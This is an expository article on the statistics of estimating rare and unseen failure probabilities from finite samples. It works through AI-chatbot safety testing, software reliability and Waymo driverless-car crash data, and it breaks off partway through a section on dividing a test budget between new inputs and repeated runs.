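# Estimating the probability of rare and unseen outcomes from finite samples

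## What a sample can and cannot show about rare outcomes

Rare-event estimation deals with outcomes so infrequent that a sample contains few or none of them. A drug trial with a few hundred patients can easily miss a side effect that will harm thousands of people once doctors prescribe the drug widely. A corpus of text lacks most of the sentences people will write next year. AI developers face the same problem when they test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to the public.

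Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 10,000 conversations for one kind of failure, such as recommending a lethal dose of a medicine, and finds none. The chatbot will go on to handle a million conversations a day. If the true probability of the failure is 1 in 100,000 per conversation, the probability that all 10,000 test conversations are free of it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905. The test would therefore miss the failure about 90% of the time, and users would then encounter it about ten times a day.

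When the probability p of a failure is small, the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of size n is close to e^(−np), so it depends mainly on np, the expected number of failures.

| True probability of the failure | Failures to expect in 10,000 test conversations | Chance of a clean test | Failures per day in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 100 |
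| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% | 1 |

Ten thousand conversations is a large test by the standards of public benchmarks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A test of that size would miss a 1-in-100,000 failure 97.9% of the time. Developers with access to real traffic can run much larger tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed past ChatGPT conversations through a new model and analysed about 1.3 million of them across four releases. They still warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a run of 1 million. There n × p is 0.1, as in the chatbot case, so the chance of missing the failure is also 90%.

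### The basic terms

A distribution is the full set of possible outcomes together with the probability of each. Here an outcome is one conversation, consisting of what the user wrote and what the model replied. The event probability p is the total probability of all conversations that contain the failure. It depends on both the model and its users, so p changes if the mix of users changes, even when the model stays the same. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, therefore define such a probability only relative to a stated distribution of prompts. Kaur points out that, as a result, finding no failures on test prompts sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption linking the two. Suppose, generously, that the company's test conversations come from exactly the distribution that its users will produce.

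The 10,000 conversations are independent draws if each comes from that distribution and none of them affects another. Testers often break this condition without noticing. Suppose they write the conversations from 400 templates, with 25 conversations per template. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction reduces the sample to the equivalent of about 2,900 independent draws.

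The support is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. The lethal-dose reply is in the support because its probability p is 1 in 100,000. It would be outside the support if the model could never produce it. In either case, we would expect the test to find no such replies.

Only a quantity that runs from low to high, such as the length of a reply, can have a tail. The tail is the region of extreme values, here the very long replies, that together have little probability. Length matters in practice because replies of thousands of words cost money, and Eshra and colleagues use the number of generated tokens (word fragments) as one of their two measures of severity.

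Missing mass is the total probability of everything that did not appear in the sample. Suppose the company sorts conversations by kind of failure, and the 10,000 include every kind except the lethal-dose reply, with probability 1 in 100,000, and a hundred others, each with probability 1 in a million. The missing mass is then 0.00001 + 0.0001, or 11 in 100,000. At a million conversations a day, that is an average of 110 failures a day of kinds the company has never seen, 100 of them from kinds that individually look negligible.

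An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a number. The simplest one divides the count of failures by n. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average estimate over many repetitions of the whole test and the true value. Counting has zero bias, but no single test of this size can produce the true value of 1 in 100,000. In 90.5% of repetitions, the company would count no failures and estimate 0. In about 9%, it would count one and estimate 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. In the remaining 0.5%, the estimate would be at least twenty times too high. These estimates average out to exactly 1 in 100,000.

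The standard error measures how much the estimate varies between repetitions. For counting, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 3.2 in 100,000, or about three times the probability the company wants to know. Relative error is the error divided by the true value. An estimate of 0 is off by only 0.00001, but its relative error is 100%. Relative error matters more for rare events because the error in the predicted number of people harmed scales with it.

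A confidence bound is a number computed from the data that lies on the correct side of the true value with a stated frequency. After zero failures in n independent draws, the 95% upper confidence bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n (hence the "rule of three"). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the same formula with the remark that "a bound is not a measurement". After its clean test, the company can state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3 in 10,000. This statement is valid but weak, because it still allows for 300 failures a day.

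### Three questions about rare outcomes

People use the phrase "rare event" for three different problems, and an answer to one can be useless for another.

We can estimate the probability of an event named in advance without knowing how other outcomes are distributed. The company wrote down "recommends a lethal dose" before it looked at the conversations, so a judge (a person, a classifier or another model) can count the conversations in which this happens.

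The missing mass is the total probability of all outcomes absent from a sample. These outcomes cannot be specified in advance, because which ones are missing depends on the sample itself. Noticing a new kind of failure is also harder than counting a known one, and Williams and colleagues quantified the difference. They assumed that their audit would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in roughly 700,000 sampled replies, and that at most ten such kinds existed. Under these assumptions, the total risk of a miss stays within 5% only if each new kind has a probability of at least about 2.86 in 100,000, which gives about twenty expected cases in the sample. For an event named in advance and a perfect judge, three expected cases are enough to keep the risk to 5%.

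Suppose the longest reply in the test ran to 8,000 tokens and the company worries about replies of 16,000. Lengths, unlike kinds of failure, have an order, so the pattern among the long replies may carry some information about longer ones. For any continuous distribution, before anyone collects the data, the chance that draw n + 1 will exceed all n earlier draws is 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest. This is the chance of exceeding the earlier maximum by any amount, even a single token, and it doesn't show how likely a reply of 16,000 tokens is.

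### The outlier risk lemma

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) gives a general form of the chatbot arithmetic, called the outlier risk lemma. If an event has probability at most 1/n, and n is at least 2, then the probability that the event is absent from n independent draws is at least 1/4.

The proof is short. One draw misses the event with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Since p is at most 1/n, this is at least (1 − 1/n)^n. At n = 2 that expression equals (1/2)² = 1/4. It only grows from there, as its logarithm shows:

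n · ln(1 − 1/n) = −(1 + 1/(2n) + 1/(3n²) + …)

Every term after the 1 shrinks as n increases, so the logarithm rises towards −1 and the expression rises towards 1/e, about 0.368. It is 0.349 at n = 10 and 0.366 at n = 100.

For tests of any realistic size, the floor is therefore nearer 37% than 25%. A failure with probability 1 in 10,000 does not appear in the company's test more than a third of the time, and then occurs a hundred times a day. The lemma holds for every distribution and every event, but it gives only a floor. When p is well below 1/n, the chance of missing the event can be much higher, as with the 90% in the opening case.

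### Hidden mass

The lemma concerns one event. McAllester and Stratos extend it to every possible estimation method by building a second distribution that we cannot distinguish from the true one using the data.

Call the true distribution D, and let H be any other distribution whatsoever. Define a mixture

D′ = (1 − 1/n) · D + (1/n) · H

We can make each draw from D′ by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability 1/n, then drawing from H if it lands heads and from D if it lands tails. By the lemma, all n tosses land tails with probability at least 1/4. When they do, the sample from D′ is the same list that sampling from D alone would have produced. An estimator uses only the list, so it must return the same answer in both cases.

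The two distributions can still differ greatly in the quantities that matter. Suppose D is a chatbot that never fails and H consists only of failures. Then p is 0 under D and 1/n under D′, so the company has no failures under D and a hundred a day under D′. If each failure costs the company a million dollars, the average cost per conversation is zero under D and $100 under D′, but the average cost in the sample can be zero under both. If H is instead spread over a billion kinds of conversation that D never produces, the support of D′ has a billion more members than the support of D.

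This limits any upper confidence bound that is distribution-free, meaning valid whatever the underlying distribution is. Suppose a method gives such a bound with 95% confidence. Under D′ the true p is 1/n, so the bound may fall below 1/n at most 5% of the time. But at least a quarter of samples from D′ consist entirely of draws from D. If the bound fell below 1/n on more than 20% of samples from D, it would do so on more than a quarter of 20%, or 5%, of samples from D′. So even for a chatbot that cannot fail, a valid method must give a bound of 1/n or higher at least 80% of the time. At n = 10,000 the more exact figure is 86%. This holds however the method computes its bound. McAllester and Stratos use the same mixture to limit what samples can establish about KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

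The argument does not depend on the mixture's contrived failure rate of exactly 1/n. A sample of size n also misses hidden mass of 1/(10n) about 90% of the time, and the chatbot in the opening case is an example. D′ need not be likely, as long as the data give no grounds for ruling it out. Ruling it out requires knowledge from elsewhere, perhaps about how the model works, and that knowledge may well be good.

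No estimator of the missing mass is guaranteed to become accurate, in relative terms, on every distribution as n grows. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. For every estimator, they found a single fixed distribution on which the relative error exceeds a set amount, with at least a set probability, at infinitely many sample sizes. They proved a parallel result for the probability of exceeding the largest value seen. The set amount in their proof is only 1 in 10,000, which they made no serious attempt to improve, so the theorem leaves open how badly a given estimator does in practice.

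Hidden mass also interferes less with lower limits than with upper limits. If the company's conversations contain forty kinds of failure, then at least forty kinds exist, whatever other outcomes are mixed into the distribution, but the sample cannot set an upper limit on the number of kinds. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) gives a general method for such one-sided bounds, which is to collect every distribution that the data do not rule out and report the smallest value of the property being estimated among them.

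### What it takes to get past the limit

Every method that reaches further adds something to the n draws, either an assumption or another source of information.

An assumption about the shape of the distribution can make it possible to estimate the missing mass. Mossel and Ohannessian show this for geometric distributions, in which each outcome's probability is a constant fraction of the one before. That fraction determines the whole distribution, so it can be estimated from the common outcomes and then used to calculate the missing mass. Only the assumption connects the common outcomes to the rare ones, so if it is false, the estimate can be wrong by any factor, and the sample may give no sign of it.

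Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make a milder assumption, about the tail only. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which is more informative than a yes or no. They fit a straight line through the ten highest values, on suitably transformed axes, and extend it. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful for a hundredfold extrapolation, but they caution that a forecast based on ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

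Other methods change how the samples are generated. Eshra and colleagues start from random strings of tokens assembled with the help of a second language model. They keep the prompts that drew the most severe replies, generate new ones from them under the same distribution, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of five stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, though the testers never had to find anything rarer than 1 in 10 at any stage. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs a severity score that rises gradually before the failure itself. A reply's length provides one, but a lethal dose might not. The method also needs a prompt distribution that the tester can manipulate, and theirs is artificial enough that they tell readers not to take the results as failure rates in deployment.

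A tester with access to the model's internals can also use them to estimate the probability of rare failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal representations to judge which partial replies seem likely to end in the failure, and devote more of their sampling to those. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, aim at probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They assume a distribution for the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, and search directly among activations under that distribution. The accuracy of their estimates depends on how closely the assumed distribution matches the real one, which is hardest to check in the far tail, where they have the fewest activations to compare with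 it.

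## Counting an event that was named in advance

The most direct way to estimate the probability p of a failure named in advance, such as the lethal-dose reply, is to run more conversations and count how often it occurs. Simple arithmetic gives the number of conversations needed.

### How precise a count is

The number of failures in n conversations has variance np(1 − p), which is where the standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) comes from. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

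√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

For rare events, the precision therefore depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 expected failures, so n = 100/p. At p = 1 in 100,000, that is 10 million conversations, which is a thousand times the company's test and ten days of its traffic. Halving the error requires four times as many conversations. About a third of estimates will still miss by more than one standard error. A 95% interval that extends 10% to either side requires (1.96/0.1)² = 384 expected failures, or 38 million conversations.

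As Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, the arithmetic requires independent conversations drawn from real use, an accurate judge, and a system that stays the same throughout. For a language model, the system includes the system prompt, retrieval step and filters as well as the weights, so a change to any of them can make the earlier count obsolete.

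### What a clean test shows

The rule of three comes from looking for the value of p at which a clean test has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the solution is about 3/n. If the true p is higher than that, clean tests happen less than 5% of the time. A tester who says "p is below 3/n" after every clean test will therefore be wrong in at most 5% of tests. This guarantee applies to the procedure over repeated tests. Saying that p has a 95% chance of lying below 3/n would require a prior belief about p. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.

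By the same rule, showing that p is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 conversations without a failure. A chatbot needs a failure probability well below that limit to pass reliably. One that fails on average once in a million conversations has a 74% chance of passing. For a 95% chance, its true probability of failure has to be about 58 times lower than the limit.

The bound doesn't hold if the company repeats the test until it passes. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and the company patches the model after each failed test, then tests again on 300,000 fresh conversations. If the patches do nothing, each test has a 5% chance of finding no failures, and the chance that at least one of ten tests finds none is 40%. Anyone who sees only the last test will mistake it for strong evidence.

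### Intervals when the count is small

Suppose the company's 10,000 conversations contain one failure, or three. Textbooks offer several 95% intervals for p, and with so few events they disagree. Here are the limits in failures per 10,000 conversations:

| Failures seen | Normal | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.2 to 5.7 | 0.1 to 4.7 |
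| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 1.0 to 8.8 | 0.8 to 8.0 |

(The first Clopper–Pearson limit is 3.7 and not 3.0 because a two-sided interval keeps only 2.5% of the error for each end.)

The normal interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the estimate itself. When the count is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the estimate were exact. When the count is low by luck, the interval is too narrow as well as too low. If the true expected number of failures is 1, the interval contains the true value only 63% of the time. In the company's case, with 0.1 expected failures, it does so less than 10% of the time.

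People still use this interval to plan tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems in safety-related uses, derives the number of test cases by limiting the interval's half-width to some allowed deviation d. Suppose the permitted failure probability is p₀ and the system's true one is about half that. The interval then stays at or below p₀ only if d is at most p₀/2, which gives n = 1.96² × (p₀/2)/(p₀/2)², or about 7.7/p₀. With that many cases, a system passes if it fails three times or fewer. But a system exactly at the limit, with 7.7 expected failures, passes about 5.2% of the time, twice the interval's nominal 2.5% error rate. The system with half the permitted failure probability passes only 47% of the time.

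The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the value of p at which the observed count or a lower one has a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the value at which the observed count or a higher one has a 2.5% chance. The interval contains the true p at least 95% of the time for every p and n, and usually more often, so it is wider than it needs to be.

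Wilson's interval makes better use of the normal approximation. It contains every value of p for which the observed count lies within 1.96 standard errors of the expected count, with the standard error computed at that p. Its upper limits are close to Clopper–Pearson's, but its lower limits are less reliable. If the true expected count is just under 0.18, a test produces at least one failure 16% of the time, and Wilson's interval then lies entirely above the true value.

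The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It is the middle 95% of the distribution for p obtained by updating a Beta(½, ½) prior on the data. After a clean test, its upper end is 2.5/n. If the true expected count is 2.6, 7.4% of tests are clean, and each of those gives an interval entirely below the true p.

For a safety claim, the upper end of the interval matters, and the sensible default is the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, which is about 3.0/n after no failures, 4.7/n after one and 7.8/n after three. This bound could apply to Zhao's example of a company that accepts a customer-support model only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. The company would need 119 conversations if none contained a serious failure, 188 if one did and 308 if three did. It should fix the number before it starts, because adding conversations after each failure is another form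 of repeated attempt.

### Comparing two systems

Developers often want to know whether a new version is worse than the old one, and that costs more than measuring either version alone against a limit. Suppose the old version fails with probability p and the new one with 2p. With n runs each, the difference between the two estimates averages p and has variance of about (p + 2p)/n. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect the difference 80% of the time, the difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

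n = 2.80² × 3p/p² ≈ 23.5/p

At p = 1 in 100,000 that is 2.35 million runs per system, in which the old version fails about 24 times and the new one about 47. Smaller increases take far more runs to detect, about 78/p per system for a 50% increase and about 430/p, or 43 million, for a 20% increase. With the company's 10,000 conversations per version, there is a 74% chance that both tests find no failures, even though the new version fails twice as often.

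Fewer runs are needed if one of the two rates is already well known, because only the other estimate carries sampling error. Detecting a doubling against a known benchmark takes about 10/p runs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, held its own crash data fixed at 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles and varied the number of human-driven miles in the benchmark. Above 100 million human-driven miles, the confidence interval hardly changed, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from Waymo's 34 crashes.

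### Stopping after a fixed number of events

Planning a test with the rule n = 100/p requires knowing p, the number the test is supposed to estimate. Inverse binomial sampling avoids this problem. The tester fixes the number of failures k in advance and keeps running until the k-th one occurs, on run N. The relative standard error is then about 1/√k, whatever the value of p. With k = 100, testing a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations takes about 100,000 conversations, and testing one that fails once in 100,000 takes about 10 million.

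When a test stops at the kth failure, on trial N, the estimate k/N is too high on average because the last trial is always a failure. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1945 that (k − 1)/(N − 1) is unbiased. The bias of k/N is small when k is 100. But if the test stops at the first failure, the average of 1/N is about p · ln(1/p), which is 11.5 times too high when p is 1 in 100,000. The stopping rule also changes the confidence interval. Three failures in a sample of fixed size n give an upper limit of 8.8/n, but the limit is 7.2/N if the test stopped at the third failure.

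If p is tiny, the run may never end, so a tester also sets a cap on the number of trials. If the run reaches the cap before the k-th failure, the ordinary bound for a fixed sample applies. For the company, a cap of 10,000 trials and no failures again gives a bound of 3 in 10,000.

### Bounds on a quantile

The same reasoning applies to numerical quantities, such as the length of a reply. The 95th percentile is the length that only 5% of replies exceed. The longest of n replies is at or above it unless all n fall below it, which has probability 0.95^n. With n = 59, that probability is just under 5%, so the longest of 59 replies is a 95% upper confidence bound for the 95th percentile, for any distribution of lengths. The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying theory in the early 1940s, and nuclear engineers still use 59 runs when a reactor simulation is too slow to run thousands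 of times.

For a general quantile q and confidence C, the requirement is 1 − q^n ≥ C, so

n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln q

The 99th percentile takes 299 runs and the 99.9th takes 2,995. This is the zero-event bound in other clothes, with "longer than the percentile" as the event. A tester who dislikes resting everything on a single extreme reply can use the r-th largest instead, provided that the chance of at least r replies above the percentile is at least C:

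1 − Σ (from j = 0 to r − 1) of C(n, j) · (1 − q)^j · q^(n − j) ≥ C

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. For 95% confidence in the 95th percentile, the second largest value takes 93 runs and the third largest takes 124. The bound is less jumpy, and tends to sit closer to the true percentile.

If the longest of the company's 10,000 replies was 8,000 tokens, the formula gives 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of replies are longer. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 longer replies daily, and the bound does not limit how long they can be.

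Conformal prediction, a popular way to attach guarantees to a model's outputs, has a matching limit. In its basic form, a tester uses n calibration scores to set a threshold that the next score will exceed with probability at most α. The threshold is the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), that rank is higher than n, so no such score exists and the only valid threshold is infinity. A finite threshold for α = 1/100,000 therefore requires at least 99,999 calibration scores, whatever scoring method is used.

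Conformal prediction also gives a weaker guarantee than Wilks's bound, because its probability is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. With 19 scores, the largest one covers 95% of future scores on average, but in any particular set of 19 it may cover much less. To be 95% sure that a particular threshold covers at least 95% of future scores, the tester again needs 59 scores. If only 1 in 100,000 future scores may exceed the threshold, the average guarantee needs about 100,000 scores and the 95%-confident one needs about 300,000.

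### Demonstrating that software is safe

Regulators' usual target for the most critical software on an airliner is a failure probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Showing by testing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and ruled out two ways around the problem. One was reliability growth modelling, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs and extrapolates it. They showed that this method still requires huge amounts of testing. A study of nine large IBM products, which Zhao recounts, suggests why. About a third of the faults each showed up, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such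 faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the reduction from removing one fault that shows up every five years.

The other route was redundancy. If three teams write three versions independently, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the probabilities suggests that two specific versions fail together once in 10 billion hours. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can confirm independence at that level by experiment, since observing or ruling out joint failures would take the testing that redundancy was meant to avoid. An AI developer who adds a content filter to a model and multiplies the two miss rates also assumes independence.

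Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If we favor no failure rate in advance and observe t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of surviving another thousand is 50%. To expect a billion hours between failures based on testing alone, one must test for about a billion hours.

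### Demonstrating that driverless cars are safe

Cars have a less strict safety target than airliners, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-event bound to the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's own death rate to within 20%, if that rate equalled the human one, would require 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by driving before selling the cars. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison.

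At the time, Google's fleet had logged about 1.3 million miles. Google's project became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 220.6 million through March. At that rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in July.

Ten years later, their division between injuries and deaths still holds up well. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads, and calls the data "unequivocal". The reduction implies about 180 such crashes, so the relative standard error from counting is only about 7%. The human crash rate is now the bigger concern, because it includes an upward adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash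 less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found a 68% lower rate of crash involvement over about 50 million miles. IIHS says differences in reporting are perhaps the greatest difficulty in such comparisons.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone than the human benchmark, a reduction of 55. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The Clopper–Pearson limits for a count of 3 are 0.6 and 8.8. Even the upper limit is only 15% of the human figure, so 3 events are enough to show a large reduction when the benchmark predicts 58.

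The headline percentage means little without the expected count. In the breakdown by city, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta all show a 100% reduction because none had a serious crash.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

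Los Angeles alone is strong evidence. Atlanta's perfect record would be unremarkable for a fleet that drives no better than people.

Waymo has still not driven enough miles to show that its death rate is below the human rate. At the 2013 rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, and if there had been none the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human figure. But Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and the anonymous incident tracker Humanoid Liability lists one in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, in which a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour ran into a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. Counting that crash raises the bound to 4.7/271.3 million, or 1.75 per 100 million miles. Excluding it because the Waymo was blameless would be fair only if the human benchmark also excluded blameless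 drivers.

Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths and said alongside its data through March 2026 that it had too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The 1.09 is also a rough benchmark, because it counts people killed per mile on all US roads in 2013, including motorcyclists, while Waymo's figures cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas and count vehicles in crashes. The unit matters because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo gives the example that the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

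The number of miles needed to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers depends on how safe the fleet is. Kalra and Paddock would declare it safer once the upper confidence bound on its death rate falls below the human rate. A fleet that is truly 20% safer would need about 5 billion miles, and even then it would pass only about half the time. A much safer fleet needs fewer miles, but even one with no deaths needs 275 million. The normal approximation is again inaccurate here. For a fleet with 90% fewer deaths, it gives a requirement of 31 million miles, but human drivers would go that far without a death 72% of the time. This is why Kalra and Paddock restrict the approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures.

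Waymo pools miles from many software releases because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. The result describes the average of those releases, and the release now on the road could be better or worse. Waymo also built up the miles largely by running its ride-hailing service, including empty trips between riders, so the evidence for fewer serious injuries arrived after the public had started taking the risk. Kalra and Paddock asked how a company could prove safety before putting its cars on sale. For deaths, a company still can't do this by driving alone.

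### What prior evidence buys

Testers usually know something about p before they start. Bayesian methods express that knowledge as a prior distribution and combine it with the count. A Beta prior is convenient because updating it only requires adding the new run counts to its parameters. A Beta(1, m) prior has the same effect as about m earlier clean runs, so after n more clean runs the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/(n + m).

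Suppose the company's previous chatbot went through 290,000 conversations without recommending a lethal dose. If that record counts in full for the new version, 10,000 clean conversations with the new version bring the bound to 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. This is thirty times lower than the 3 in 10,000 that the new test supports alone, but the whole improvement depends on the new version being as safe as the old one. If the company counts each old conversation as a tenth of a new one, the bound is about 1 in 13,000, but it cannot work out the right discount from a clean test.

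The choice of prior affects the result even when the tester tries to pick an uninformative one. After n runs with no failures, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 3.0/n, the Jeffreys prior gives 1.9/n, and a Beta(0.1, 1) prior, which puts more weight near zero, gives 0.58/n. The three bounds would converge if there were many failures, but a rare event produces few or none.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew up in software reliability, asks the tester for less. Instead of a whole distribution the tester states one belief, for example 90% confidence that p is at most 1 in a million, perhaps from knowledge of how the developers built the system. The method then searches every prior that fits this belief for the one that makes the conclusion weakest. Call the belief θ, the value it concerns ε, and the limit to be shown b. After a clean test the worst case is easy to find. It puts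 the whole of θ exactly at ε, where clean runs are least likely among the good values, and everything else just above b, where they are most likely among the bad ones. The posterior odds that p is below b are then at least

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(b − ε))

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. With θ = 90%, ε = 1 in a million and b = 1 in 100,000, that takes 83,000 clean conversations, instead of the 300,000 needed by counting alone. With θ = 50% it takes 327,000, so a weak belief doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed.

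A single failure reduces the confidence in the claim to zero. The stated belief allows p to be exactly zero, so the worst-case prior now puts all of θ at that value, which one failure rules out. To recover any confidence, the tester must also state a lower limit on p, such as 1 in 10 million. Even then, with one failure the worst case takes about 540,000 conversations, more than the 474,000 that the Clopper–Pearson bound needs with no prior.

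Waymo has also used simulation to gather evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software through them. The software avoided all of the crashes when it drove the vehicle that started them, and 82% when it drove the other vehicle. This is a good reason to begin with some confidence, but reconstructions of human crashes don't include any new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

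For the airliner, almost all the confidence has to come from prior evidence. Suppose the claim is one failure in a billion hours, and a generous test programme runs for 100,000 hours without a failure. In the worst case, the testing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at most e^0.0001, or 1.0001, so anyone who is 95% confident after the tests must have been about 95% confident before them.

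## Dividing a test budget between new inputs and repeated runs

A language model usually chooses each token with some randomness, so the same input can get a safe reply on one run and a reply recommending a lethal dose on the next. The counts so far did not measure this variation, because each test conversation used a different input and ran only once. A company with a budget of 10,000 runs could instead write 100 inputs and run each 100 times. That test takes less work to prepare, but it is far less informative about some kinds of risk.

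The per-input failure probability p_i is the chance that the model fails on a single run of input i. The event probability p is the average of p_i over the inputs that users send. If p is 1 in 1,000, that can mean that 1 input in 1,000 always fails, that every input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run, or anything in between.

### Why one run per input gives the best average

Suppose a tester draws M inputs at random, runs the model K times on each, and reports the overall share of failures. For a given input, the share of failed runs has mean p_i and variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K. The p_i also differ from input to input, with a variance σ². Adding the two parts, one input's share has variance σ² + w/K, where w is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). The tester averages M independent shares, which divides the variance by M:

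Var = σ²/M + w/(MK)

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, prove this formula for benchmark scores. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Since the average of p_i² is p² + σ², w equals p(1 − p) − σ², and the formula becomes

Var = (p(1 − p) + (K − 1)σ²)/(MK)

For a fixed total of MK runs, this variance is smallest at K = 1, unless σ² = 0, in which case all inputs are equally risky and K makes no difference. At K = 1 the variance is p(1 − p)/M, as in ordinary counting, so a tester who wants only the average risk doesn't need to know how the risk is spread across inputs.

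Two chatbots can both have p = 1 in 1,000 but fail in different ways. The first always fails on 1 input in 1,000 and never on the rest. If a company tests it on 100 inputs, running each 100 times, there is a 90% chance that the test includes no bad inputs (0.999^100 = 0.905). If the test includes one, it records 100 failures and the estimate of p is 1 in 100, ten times too high. The second chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run, whatever the input, and the same test finds about ten failures. The relative standard error of the estimate is 316% for the first chatbot and 32% for the second. With 10,000 inputs run once each, it is 32% for both.

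The ratio ρ = σ²/(p(1 − p)) measures where a system lies between these extremes. It is the correlation between two runs on the same input. K runs on one input are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent runs. The same correction gave an effective sample size of about 2,900 for the 10,000 conversations from 400 templates.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured ρ for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. The median was 0.74, so five runs gave about as much information as 1.3 independent runs. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% compared with one run per problem. The study used a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls randomness), and repeats would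 probably help more at a higher one. Treating all 495 runs as independent would make the interval about half as wide as it should be.

### When new inputs are expensive

Repeats become worthwhile when someone has to write and check each new input. If an input costs as much as c runs, a budget of B runs pays for M = B/(c + K) inputs. The variance is then proportional to (σ² + w/K)(c + K), which is smallest at

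K = √(c · w/σ²)

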